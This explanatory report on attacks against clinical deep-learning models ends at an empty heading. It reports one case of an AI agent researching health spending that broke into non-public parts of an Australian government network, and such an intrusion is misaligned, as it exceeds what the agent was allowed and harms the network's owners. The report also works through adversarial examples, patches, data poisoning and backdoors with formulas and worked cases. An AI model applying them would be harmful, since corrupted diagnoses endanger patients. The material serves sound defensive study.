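# Security risks to deep-learning models in healthcare and how attacks on them are measured

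## Where clinical deep-learning systems can be attacked, and by whom

Deep learning builds software from examples instead of written rules. To make a program that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, a developer collects thousands of X-rays that doctors have already read, and a computer adjusts a very large formula, the model, until its answers mostly agree with the doctors'. Such models read X-rays, retinal photographs and heart traces, and related ones answer clinical questions in text. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it had approved the first image-reading algorithm that can diagnose without a clinician's input, as Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) noted in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, an early paper on the security of such models.

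Hospitals already defend their computers against theft and ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the owner pays. Deep-learning models can be attacked in additional ways, even when the code around them has no bugs. An attacker can feed a model a manipulated image, corrupt its training data, or query it until its answers reveal information about the patients in that data. Finlayson and colleagues stress that someone who merely submits data can steer the output without access to the model itself or the computers that host it.

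### How a model turns pixels into a score

A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A neural network passes those numbers through layers of small arithmetic units, and is called "deep" if it has many layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, or parameters, adds up the results and outputs the total, usually after replacing a negative total with zero. A network commonly has millions of weights. The last layer produces a score between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold, say 0.5, above which the software flags the X-ray as diseased.

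Training sets the weights. For each training image the computer compares the score with the doctor's label and works out the loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the label. For an X-ray that does show disease, a common choice is the negative logarithm of the score: a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry tells how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The computer moves every weight a small step the other way, then repeats this over the whole collection many times. With θ for the weights, x for the image, y for the label, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one round of training is

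θ ← θ − η ∇<sub>θ</sub>L(θ, x, y)

An attacker can hold a model's weights fixed and compute the gradient of its error with respect to the input pixels instead of the weights. This gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error. Adjusting all the pixels accordingly produces an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output.

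### Counting the errors

Suppose a hospital tests its model on 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 from patients with a disease and 900 from patients without it. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Model flags disease | Model clears patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has the disease | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Patient does not | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model correctly flags, here 85 out of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears, 810 out of 900, or 90%. Accuracy counts both kinds of correct answer and is 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%.

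Suppose an attacker who wants disease to be missed alters the 100 diseased X-rays, and the model then flags only 17 of the 85 it flagged before and none of the other 15. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the outcome counted as success. Here it is 80%, because the attack changed 68 of the 85 correct answers, though papers differ on which attempts to include in the denominator. Sensitivity falls from 85% to 17%, but accuracy falls only from 89.5% to 82.7%, because 900 of the 1,000 X-rays are from healthy patients and were not altered. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might attribute the drop to a new scanner rather than an attack.

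### One chest X-ray model, from archive to ward

Attackers can target a model through the archive of images used to train it. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard method, supervised learning, in which every training image is labelled with the answer the model should give. For a chest X-ray, that might be "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) or "no finding". Anyone who can add images or edit labels can change what the finished model does, which is known as data poisoning. This requires write access to the archive or the labelling tool, but if the developer gathers images from the public or from partner hospitals, an attacker may only need to contribute some. Read access is enough to breach confidentiality. In one real case, Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school in New York, acknowledged that patient information had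 been improperly used in radiology AI research, according to *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026).

At the training stage, someone with access to the developer's computers could alter the code or the weights directly. Few medical developers train a network from scratch, so an attacker could also tamper with the network they start from. Finlayson and colleagues observed that nearly all the most successful published methods in medical imaging adapted one of a small set of networks that other people had trained on everyday photographs. Tampering with one popular network could therefore affect many products. Reliance on public networks also makes it easier to attack a product without tampering. An attacker can train a stand-in from the same public network and similar public X-rays, build adversarial examples on it, and try them on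 the real product. When an example built on one model also fools another, researchers call it transfer.

After a hospital buys the product, an attacker inside the vendor, or anywhere along the channel that delivers software updates, could substitute an altered model. That model could contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. The hospital's acceptance test would probably measure sensitivity and specificity on ordinary X-rays, which lack the trigger, so the altered model would pass. Weaknesses discovered after the purchase may also remain for years, because hospital software changes slowly. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of the dictionary of diagnostic codes. In 2013 most American hospitals still used an edition published in 1978, although its successor dated from 1990.

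Once the model is in service, each X-ray travels from the scanner to the hospital's image archive and then to the AI product. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot* describes one such route in the National Health Service (NHS). Hospital trusts send images from their local systems to a central platform, which forwards each one to the product suited to the body part and type of image. The product then sends its reading back to the platform. The traffic will grow, because the government has pledged £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every trust in England by 2029, according to a news item displayed alongside Digital Health's article *University Hospitals of Leicester evaluates safety of AI software*.

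At every hop, someone with write access could change an image's pixels between the exposure and the prediction. That requires a login, which intruders can obtain. Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, catalogued 44 hacking groups, malware families and campaigns that had targeted healthcare. Of these, 12 used valid accounts, whose activity looks like ordinary work in the logs. On a central platform, one stolen account with broad enough rights could also give an intruder access to images from several hospitals.

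As one remedy, Finlayson and colleagues propose that the scanner store a hash of each image as soon as it captures the image. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if any pixel does, which makes later tampering detectable. It doesn't protect against changes made before the image exists. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist sticking a patterned patch on the lens of a retinal camera, which would take a few minutes alone with the equipment and no network access.

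At prediction time, an attacker may need only a customer's permission to submit images and see the scores. Enough queries reveal how changes to an image affect its score. Queries can also support membership inference, an attack that works out whether a given person's record was in the training data. An attacker who controls the server could change the decision threshold or overwrite the result without altering any images.

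How a corrupted score affects a patient depends on who acts on it. In the LungIMPACT trial, which ran in five NHS trusts, the software moved abnormal-looking chest X-rays up the queue so that a radiologist would read them sooner, and usual care otherwise stayed the same. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, reported no significant reduction in the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis. An attacker who suppressed the flags would therefore mostly remove a benefit that the trial could not detect. Moving one chosen patient to the back of the queue might still delay that patient's diagnosis, which the trial's average would not show. Where software diagnoses alone, as the FDA allowed in 2018, no reader can catch a wrong score before it determines the decision.

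### Threat models

A claim that a model resists attack is meaningful only when the attack is specified. Security researchers therefore start from a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and at what point in the model's life. *Security and Privacy in Machine Learning for Health Systems* (de Aguiar, Traina and Traina, 2023) reviews 40 papers and sorts attacks along similar lines. It classifies them by whether they target the training data or the inputs, by how much the attacker knows, and by whether they harm integrity (the answers are right), availability (the system works when a clinician needs it) or privacy. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only what the product shows its users, but may also use a stand-in model. Grey-box attacks fall between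 the two.

Studies should state the attacker's capability as a number where possible. For altered images, researchers usually limit the size of the change, for instance by capping how many brightness levels any one pixel can shift. They call this limit the perturbation budget, written ε. A model can resist attacks well at one budget and fail completely at twice that budget.

Applied to the chest X-ray model, the parts of a threat model separate three kinds of attack:

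| | On inputs | On training data | On confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong answer on chosen X-rays | A model that errs later, in general or only when a trigger appears | Facts about patients in the training data |
| Knowledge | Weights, or only scores and a stand-in model | How the developer collects and labels data; often little about the final model | Usually scores; sometimes weights |
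| Capability | Change pixels, within a budget | Add or alter images or labels | Submit queries and read answers |
| Timing | At prediction | Before or during training | After training |

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses the same division, which it takes from a 2018 survey of machine-learning security. The division matters in practice because a defence against one kind of attack rarely works against another. A hash can expose a tampered X-ray, but it can't detect a mislabelled one that was already in the archive. Solving either problem would do little to stop a researcher who sends the model genuine X-rays to learn who was in the training set.

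### Who would gain

Most published arguments about why someone would attack these systems draw on the American payment system. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, 17.8% of its GDP, and one estimate cited by Finlayson and colleagues put medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. Much of the healthcare money is paid out according to diagnostic codes. Providers who choose the highest-paying code, whether or not it best fits the patient, are "upcoding", and insurers spend millions on staff and software to catch them. Insurers also often require a particular test as proof before they pay. Finlayson and colleagues expected that insurers would next require an algorithm to confirm the diagnosis.

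If insurers rely on algorithms to approve claims, anyone who can manipulate an algorithm's output can influence payments. A Florida dermatologist, for example, received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. If an insurer had required a model to confirm from a photograph that each operation was needed, such a doctor could have altered the photographs. He could have done this only for borderline moles, where specialists often disagree and a human reviewer could not have proved wrongdoing.

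Insurers have the opposite interest. Suppose an insurer must cover eye surgery for every patient whom a model diagnoses with diabetic eye disease. The insurer cannot change that rule, but it could alter mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify.

Drug trials offer the largest single financial reward for an attack. In one study, the median revenue of a cancer drug was as high as $1.67 billion four years after approval, and trials of such drugs often use tumour size on CT scans as one measure of success. If the FDA allowed a model to measure the tumours, a company that controlled the scans could alter them to bias the result, and they would still look unaltered to anyone who inspected them after publication.

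Finlayson and colleagues call these examples hypothetical, and each depends on an algorithm holding a gatekeeping role that they predicted but did not observe. In each example, the attacker handles the image as part of his normal business and somebody else's algorithm judges it, so he doesn't need to break in. Other people have since suggested motives that fit outsiders better. Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine, who led a study of AI-generated X-rays, warned of lawsuits built on fabricated fractures in a Reuters report that The Straits Times ran as *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno, described an extortionist who corrupts a small part of a hospital's images and sells the list of which ones to trust.

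Attackers may have easier ways to get what they want than manipulating a medical model. Matthew Lungren, then associate director of Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, found the scenarios in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) a bit far-fetched. "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly," he said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019). A doctor who wants to overbill, for example, can write down a different billing code. Finlayson conceded in the same article that a doctor who wanted to kill a patient would have far more effective methods than altering a cancer diagnosis.

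The record of ordinary crime supports Lungren's view of intruders. The 2024 break-in at Change Healthcare, an American payments company, affected 192.7 million people and cost $2.4 billion, according to Rahi and colleagues. A criminal with that kind of access can sell the data or lock the files, and gains little by making a chest X-ray model misread some scans. Cuocolo's extortion scheme does offer a way to make money, but it would take more work than ransomware.

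The objection is weaker when the attacker is a dishonest provider, because insurers learn to block the easy frauds. A provider could, for example, submit another patient's diseased X-ray instead of an adversarial example. But Finlayson and colleagues point out that medical images are often nearly as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch the swap by checking each X-ray against the patient's earlier ones and against everything providers had submitted before. A subtly altered X-ray of the right patient would pass that check. The threat therefore depends mainly on how much payers come to rely on an algorithm's reading before they release money, and the publications from 2018 and 2019 offer forecasts on that point but no data. Lungren still wanted much stricter testing of medical AI before release, including tests with adversarial attacks.

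### The record of real incidents

Searches of news coverage, the web, preprints and the PubMed index up to early October 2026 found no confirmed malicious attack on a deployed clinical model. The searches were short and did not cover incident databases, so they do not establish that none has occurred. The result agrees with what specialists have written. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019), some of whose members co-wrote the *Science* article, said that adversarial examples had not yet had much impact in the real world. In 2026, Rahi and colleagues complained that threat models for clinical AI were still based mainly on laboratory demonstrations.

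Their own paper tries to close that gap. They assembled 1,214 records of techniques that known attackers of healthcare had used, and mapped them onto five parts of a hospital's AI systems. For 33 techniques they relied on cross-references from MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the standard catalogues of attack methods. They acknowledge that they inferred the rest of the mapping themselves. The mapping makes a fair case that the people who already break into hospitals could reach the AI there, but it cannot show that any of them has tried to fool a model.

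Several real incidents involved both AI and health data but were not attacks on clinical models, though people may mistake them for such attacks. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports two. In Ontario in 2024, an automated note-taker joined a meeting of hospital physicians through an old calendar invitation, transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom had left the hospital. This was a leak with no attacker. In the summer of 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an OpenAI agent researching health spending broke into non-public parts of an Australian government network with information on the national health programme. Here an AI agent carried out the intrusion, and nobody had manipulated a diagnostic model. The Weill Cornell case, a misuse of records during research, also belongs in this group.

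Laboratory demonstrations are plentiful by comparison. Finlayson and colleagues fooled three medical image classifiers that they had built themselves, and Tordjman's group showed radiologists fake X-rays in a reading exercise. These experiments show that an attack is technically possible under the conditions tested. Scenarios are further removed from real attacks. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* combines results from published experiments with attack scenarios that its authors constructed, some involving insiders. The attack that worries Bettelheim's experts, in which an outsider hijacks a hospital assistant with planted instructions, is also hypothetical.

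An unsigned web page, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, claims that an attacker altered some 340 to 400 chest X-rays over about six weeks at an unnamed NHS trust in the East of England, and that the attack was confirmed in May 2026. News and web searches found nothing to back this up. The details also fit together poorly. The attacker supposedly designed the alterations to produce confident negative scores, yet the vendor supposedly noticed because scores had drifted towards the middle of the range. CyberScoop has described entirely fictional breach reports that language models generated with plausible technical detail. The NHS story could still be true, but it cannot count as an incident without a named trust, a named vendor or an official statement.

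The lack of recorded attacks should give hospitals some comfort, since ransomware gangs have had access for years and evidently preferred to use it in other ways. But public records omit many of the breaches that hospitals detect. International Business Times UK reported in *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026) that NHS trusts had investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 and referred only 409 of them, about 14%, to the data-protection regulator. Attacks on a model could also go undetected, because an X-ray with a few thousand faintly altered pixels looks normal to the radiologist and the resulting wrong score looks like one of the model's ordinary mistakes.

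## Small input changes that alter a diagnosis

An attacker who can change every pixel of an X-ray by a tiny amount must choose which pixels to brighten and which to darken. Random choices barely change the model's score, because their effects mostly cancel out. The gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels gives a good choice for every pixel at once, and most attacks researchers have tried on medical images start from this gradient.

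### The fast gradient sign method

Write J(x) for the model's loss on an image x, with the weights and the correct label held fixed. Let g be the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, so that g<sub>i</sub> tells how steeply the loss rises as pixel i gets brighter. If the attacker adds a small change η<sub>i</sub> to each of the n pixels, the new loss is approximately

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g<sub>1</sub>η<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub>η<sub>2</sub> + … + g<sub>n</sub>η<sub>n</sub>

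The perturbation budget keeps every η<sub>i</sub> between −ε and +ε. Each pixel has its own term in the sum, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where g<sub>i</sub> is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. One formula covers both cases:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> J(x))

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The method needs one gradient calculation, while training a model repeats similar calculations many thousands of times.

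An invented linear model with four inputs illustrates the arithmetic. Each input is the brightness of one region of an X-ray, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and subtracts 1.6 to get a total z. It turns z into a score p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) and flags disease if p exceeds 0.5. For a patient who has the disease, the loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to the inputs is −(1 − p) times the weights.

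For the original image, z = 3(0.50) − 2(0.40) + 4(0.40) − 1(0.30) − 1.6 = 0.4. The score is 0.60, and the model correctly flags disease. An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.05 then makes these changes:

| Region | Weight | Original brightness | Gradient of the loss | Change | Altered brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 | −1.20 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.40 | +0.80 | +0.05 | 0.45 |
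| 3 | 4 | 0.40 | −1.61 | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.30 | +0.40 | +0.05 | 0.35 |

Now z = 3(0.45) − 2(0.45) + 4(0.35) − 1(0.35) − 1.6 = −0.1. The score drops to 0.475, and the model no longer flags disease. Changes of the same size in other directions have much less effect. If the attacker brightens regions 1 and 2 and darkens regions 3 and 4, z falls only to 0.3, the score is 0.57, and the model still flags disease.

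A change of 5% of the brightness range might be visible, but attackers can use far smaller changes on real images because these contain so many numbers. A common input size, 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels, has 150,528 values. If the model's weights are similar in size, the total effect of well-chosen changes grows in proportion to that count, while the total effect of random changes grows only with its square root. Well-chosen changes are then about 388 times as effective as random changes of the same size.

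Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost like linear models. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation at the time. However, many networks are exactly linear only within small regions of the space of possible images, and they bend at the borders between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and that the network bent more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still works on deep networks, but this bending means that near-linearity can't be the full reason.

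### Repeated steps within the budget

Where a network bends, the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps of size α and recalculating the gradient after each one:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = Π( x<sub>t</sub> + α · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> J(x<sub>t</sub>)) )

The symbol Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Suppose a pixel starts at grey level 120, with ε set to 4 levels and α to 3. The first step takes the pixel to 123. The second would take it to 126, so the projection returns it to 124. If the gradient then changes sign, the third step lowers the pixel to 121. Attackers often start from a random point inside the budget instead of the original image.

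On the four-region model, PGD would give the same result as FGSM because the signs of the gradient never change. On deep networks, the extra steps can make a large difference. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked a skin-lesion classifier with a budget of 1/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most one of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. The classifier's accuracy was 87.6% on unaltered images, 30.0% under FGSM and 0.4% under 20 steps of PGD.

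### Universal perturbations and patches

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker must have the image before the model processes it. A universal perturbation removes this requirement because it is a single faint pattern that makes a model misclassify most of the images it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016).

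*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) illustrates one way to build such a pattern, using a collection of images. The attacker adds the current pattern to each image in turn. If the model still classifies the image correctly, the attacker finds the smallest extra change that alters the classification and adds it to the pattern. After enough images, the pattern also works on new ones without further computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their patterns "doubly universal" because they also caused errors in networks other than the one used to build them.

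In a related attack, called an adversarial patch, the attacker can change a small area of the image by any amount but must leave the rest alone, so the patch is visible to anyone who looks at the image. The attacker searches for the patch that maximises the model's average score for the wrong answer over many images, positions, rotations and sizes, so the patch doesn't need careful placement.

### The first tests on retinas, chests and skin

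Finlayson and colleagues were among the first to apply these methods to medical images. They built three classifiers from public data: one for diabetic eye disease serious enough to refer, one for collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. Each was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, trained first on everyday photographs and then on medical images. They kept 12% to 15% of each dataset for testing.

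Their PGD attack took 20 steps with ε = 0.02, which is about 5 grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and half that if they run from −1 to 1. For the black-box attacks, they built the perturbations on a second, independently trained model and tested them on the first. As a control for the patches, they pasted in ordinary medical images that the model had rated as the clearest cases of the wrong diagnosis.

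| Accuracy | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each classifier chose between two answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50% on a balanced test. The white-box attack made the models wrong every time, with an average confidence of 100%, compared with 90% to 96% on the original images. A hospital that asked a radiologist to check only the low-confidence cases would have caught almost none of these errors. The control patches caused far fewer errors, so the adversarial patches did not work simply by covering part of the image.

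The black-box results apply to an attacker who already knows a lot about the target. The second model had the same architecture (arrangement of layers) as the target. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, point out that all earlier black-box studies of medical models, including this one, also gave the attacker the target's training data. Someone attacking a commercial product might not know the architecture or have the training data.

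Researchers still run this kind of test on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and images of skin lesions, as in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026), which uses 256 images of each type.

### What makes an attack transfer

Bortsova and colleagues measured how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's guesses about the target model. They trained two architectures on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, and assumed the attacker could not query the target. They set ε to 1% of the brightness range, the largest change that still looked subtle to them on all three kinds of image.

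They scored the models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0 means that the model ranks every pair the wrong way round. The target models in this table had all started from networks trained on everyday photographs, which developers call pre-training:

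| AUC of a pre-trained target | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Stand-in pre-trained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Stand-in pre-trained, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Stand-in not pre-trained, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Stand-in not pre-trained, different architecture | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

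For the retinal model, shared pre-training mattered more than shared architecture. An attacker whose model shared only the target's pre-training lowered the AUC to 0.24, compared with 0.80 for one whose model shared only its architecture. Attacks between retinal models that had both started from random weights were also weaker, lowering the AUC from 0.86 to 0.44 when the architectures matched. On lymph-node images, however, the models without pre-training were easier to attack. Pre-training had not improved accuracy on those images, and across the three image types it increased attack transfer most where it had improved accuracy most.

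Training data also affected how well the attacks worked. The team split each collection into two halves by patient. When the stand-in was trained on one half and a target with the same architecture on the other, the attacks were much weaker for all three kinds of image. Attacks hardly affected models that had started from random weights and were trained on only a tenth as much data.

A control experiment confirmed that the pattern of the changes causes the drop in performance. An FGSM attack with the same budget lowered the average AUC of the randomly initialized retinal models from 0.86 to 0.44. Shuffling the same changes at random among the pixels gave an AUC of 0.85.

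Attacks are usually thought to transfer between models because models trained for the same task learn many of the same fragile patterns, even if their weights are quite different. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, use this to explain why a group of models that vote on each diagnosis can all fail together.

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers not to rely entirely on standard networks and public data, and not to publish their designs. But pre-training raised the retinal model's AUC from 0.86 to 0.94 on unaltered images, and a developer who gave it up would lose that improvement for every patient. Keeping designs secret would also limit transparency and peer review, which are the reasons Finlayson and colleagues expected medical developers to publish their architectures.

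Keeping a model secret also protects it less than an average result may suggest. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested attacks between 60 programs that detect AI-generated pictures, in all 3,540 ordered pairs. A target could resist attacks built on one stand-in model but fail against those built on another, so a low average success rate hid real weaknesses. The programs were not medical, but the same problem probably affects tests of medical models. A developer who tries one stand-in and sees little transfer has learned mostly about that stand-in. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) addresses how to measure transfer between medical imaging models.

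### Printed and photographed attacks

All these attacks feed altered digital inputs directly to the model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested whether an attack could still work on printed images. They printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor lighting, and gave the cropped photos to the model. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the model still misclassified a large portion of them, especially those made with FGSM.

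*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a later repeat with a different printer and phone that had the opposite result. The researchers printed six images with budgets of 2 to 16 grey levels, and the printing destroyed ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations. They then adjusted the digital files using the loss calculated from the model's answers to the photographs instead of the files. The attacks worked again, in many cases reducing accuracy to zero, though they performed poorly on images that had never been printed. The test was small, but it suggests that a physical attacker has to plan for the particular printer and camera.

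Most medical images are never printed. Finlayson and colleagues add that hospitals take them with standard positioning and exposure, so an attack needs to withstand less variation than one on a self-driving car. Physical attacks matter mainly where the attacker can change what the camera captures but not the image file, as with the patch on a retinal camera's lens.

### Heart traces and the need to look plausible

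Changes small enough to go unnoticed in a photograph can be obvious in an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's voltage as a curve over time. PGD moves each point up or down without keeping the curve smooth between neighbouring points, which produces small square steps that a heart would not produce.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) found a way round this in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*. They attacked a 13-layer network that had won a 2017 competition to classify recordings from a single pair of electrodes, like those smartwatches make. The network classified each recording as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), another rhythm or noise, and was 88% accurate on the three rhythm classes.

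The team's attack replaces each point of the perturbation with a weighted average of its neighbours, where nearer points count for more. It does this with five widths of average, from 5 to 19 points, and combines the results. PGD then searches for the perturbation that does the most damage after smoothing, which works better than smoothing a finished attack and hoping that it still fools the model. In symbols, with θ for the raw perturbation, K<sub>j</sub> for the five sets of averaging weights and ⊛ for the averaging operation,

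x′ = x + (1/5) · (θ ⊛ K<sub>1</sub> + … + θ ⊛ K<sub>5</sub>)

The attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the traces the network had read correctly. Two specialists compared 250 pairs of original and altered traces and judged, on average, that both traces showed the same class of rhythm in 246.5 pairs. Asked to tell altered traces from real ones, the specialists picked out 95% of the plain PGD examples but only 62% of the smooth ones. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the smooth examples were hard, but not impossible, to detect.

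Such examples were not rare. The team added random noise to one altered trace 1,000 times and smoothed the results, and the network misclassified all 1,000. The same procedure produced new adversarial examples for 87.6% of the traces they had successfully attacked.

*ECGadv* (2019) similarly reports that most volunteers found a change limited by its smoothness harder to see than one limited by its overall size. Cardiologists who read a shuffled set of 48 original and altered traces gave each altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. A perturbation budget is therefore a poor measure of stealth unless it suits the type of data. For heart traces, a cap on the change at each point still allows square steps that a cardiologist would spot.

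Both teams altered recordings in software. An attacker who had to inject a signal into the electrodes would also face electrical noise and would not know exactly when each heartbeat was coming. The "adversarial beats" in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) were an attempt to design an attack that accounts for physical constraints like these.

### Are medical models more fragile than others?

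Ma and colleagues argued that medical-image models are easier to attack than models trained on everyday photographs. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range, projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks reduced the accuracy of their retinal and chest X-ray models to 0%. At a limit of 0.3/255, the chest X-ray model's accuracy was 0.6%. They wrote that attacks on everyday photographs often need a limit above 8/255.

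The comparison is uneven because Ma and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success. They took the 8/255 figure from another paper, on attacks that had to produce one particular wrong answer, which is much harder when a model has a thousand categories. A closer match comes from the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), which reports error rates of 63% to 69% under FGSM on a large set of everyday photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32. In Ma's tests, FGSM at 1/255 caused errors on 98% to 99% of the retinal and X-ray images and 70% of the skin images. These results still suggest that medical models are more fragile, but the networks differed and one result for each side is not conclusive.

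An ordinary 8-bit image file stores only whole grey levels, so the smallest changes, such as a third of a level, would disappear when the attacker saved the file. The attack would need a file format with finer gradations, which many hospital X-ray files have, or direct access to the numbers entering the network.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the fragility of medical models:

- **Texture.** Ma and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected the loss and found that in some medical images these covered far more of the picture than in everyday photographs. They accept that this is only part of the answer, since some everyday photographs have complex textures too.
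- **Oversized networks.** Ma and colleagues put more weight on the use of networks designed for a thousand categories to answer simple medical questions. They plotted the loss around individual images and found that it rose very steeply near medical images and stayed fairly flat near everyday ones. The plots fit the explanation, but a direct test would train smaller networks on the same images and attack those.
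- **Data.** *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists small and unbalanced datasets among the causes. The experiments of Bortsova and colleagues complicate this, because models that had learned from small datasets resisted transferred attacks well if they had not been pre-trained.

Ma and colleagues also found that the attacks disturbed the inner layers of the medical networks so strongly that simple detectors could separate attacked images from clean ones. Their best detector had an AUC above 0.99 on every dataset. However, these attacks were not designed to avoid detection. The team expected that future attacks might imitate the patterns that normal images produce in those layers, and Bortsova and colleagues note that many proposed defences failed once the attacker knew about them.

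### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The most developed explanation is that a network learns any pattern that helps it predict the label, whether or not a doctor would recognise it. A robust feature is a pattern that still points to the correct diagnosis after the most damaging change the attacker is allowed to make. An enlarged heart would be one. A non-robust feature helps on ordinary images, but a tiny change can make it point to a different diagnosis. A faint regularity in the grain of the image might predict disease well and still be non-robust. On this view, the attacker alters patterns that the model uses because they do help predict the diagnosis. Wiedeman and Wang consider this the most unifying explanation they know of.

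Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, published in April 2026, tested it on five public collections: colon tissue under the microscope, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound. Their experiment isolates non-robust features in four steps:

1. Train a model on the original images.
2. For each training image that the model reads correctly, pick another label at random and use 100 steps of PGD, with ε = 4/255, to make the model give that label.
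3. Build a new training set from the altered images and give each one its random label. To a person, every image looks unchanged and most of the labels look wrong.
4. Train a second model on the new set and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

In the new set, the labels are related only to the faint patterns that PGD inserted, not to the visible anatomy. A model trained on this set should therefore do no better than chance on real images, unless those patterns also carry information about the diagnosis.

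The second model did much better than chance on all five collections. The team measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each class so that a common class can't dominate the score. The model scored 59% on colon tissue, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%.

The result explains why medical models are fragile, but not why they would be more fragile than other models, because earlier researchers had found the same kind of features in everyday photographs. It also weakens the idea that pre-trained networks are the root of the problem, since Mouton and colleagues used no pre-training and their standard models were still defenceless. All the images were 32 pixels square, and the team has not yet tested larger images or newer types of network.

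### Training on attacked images, and the price

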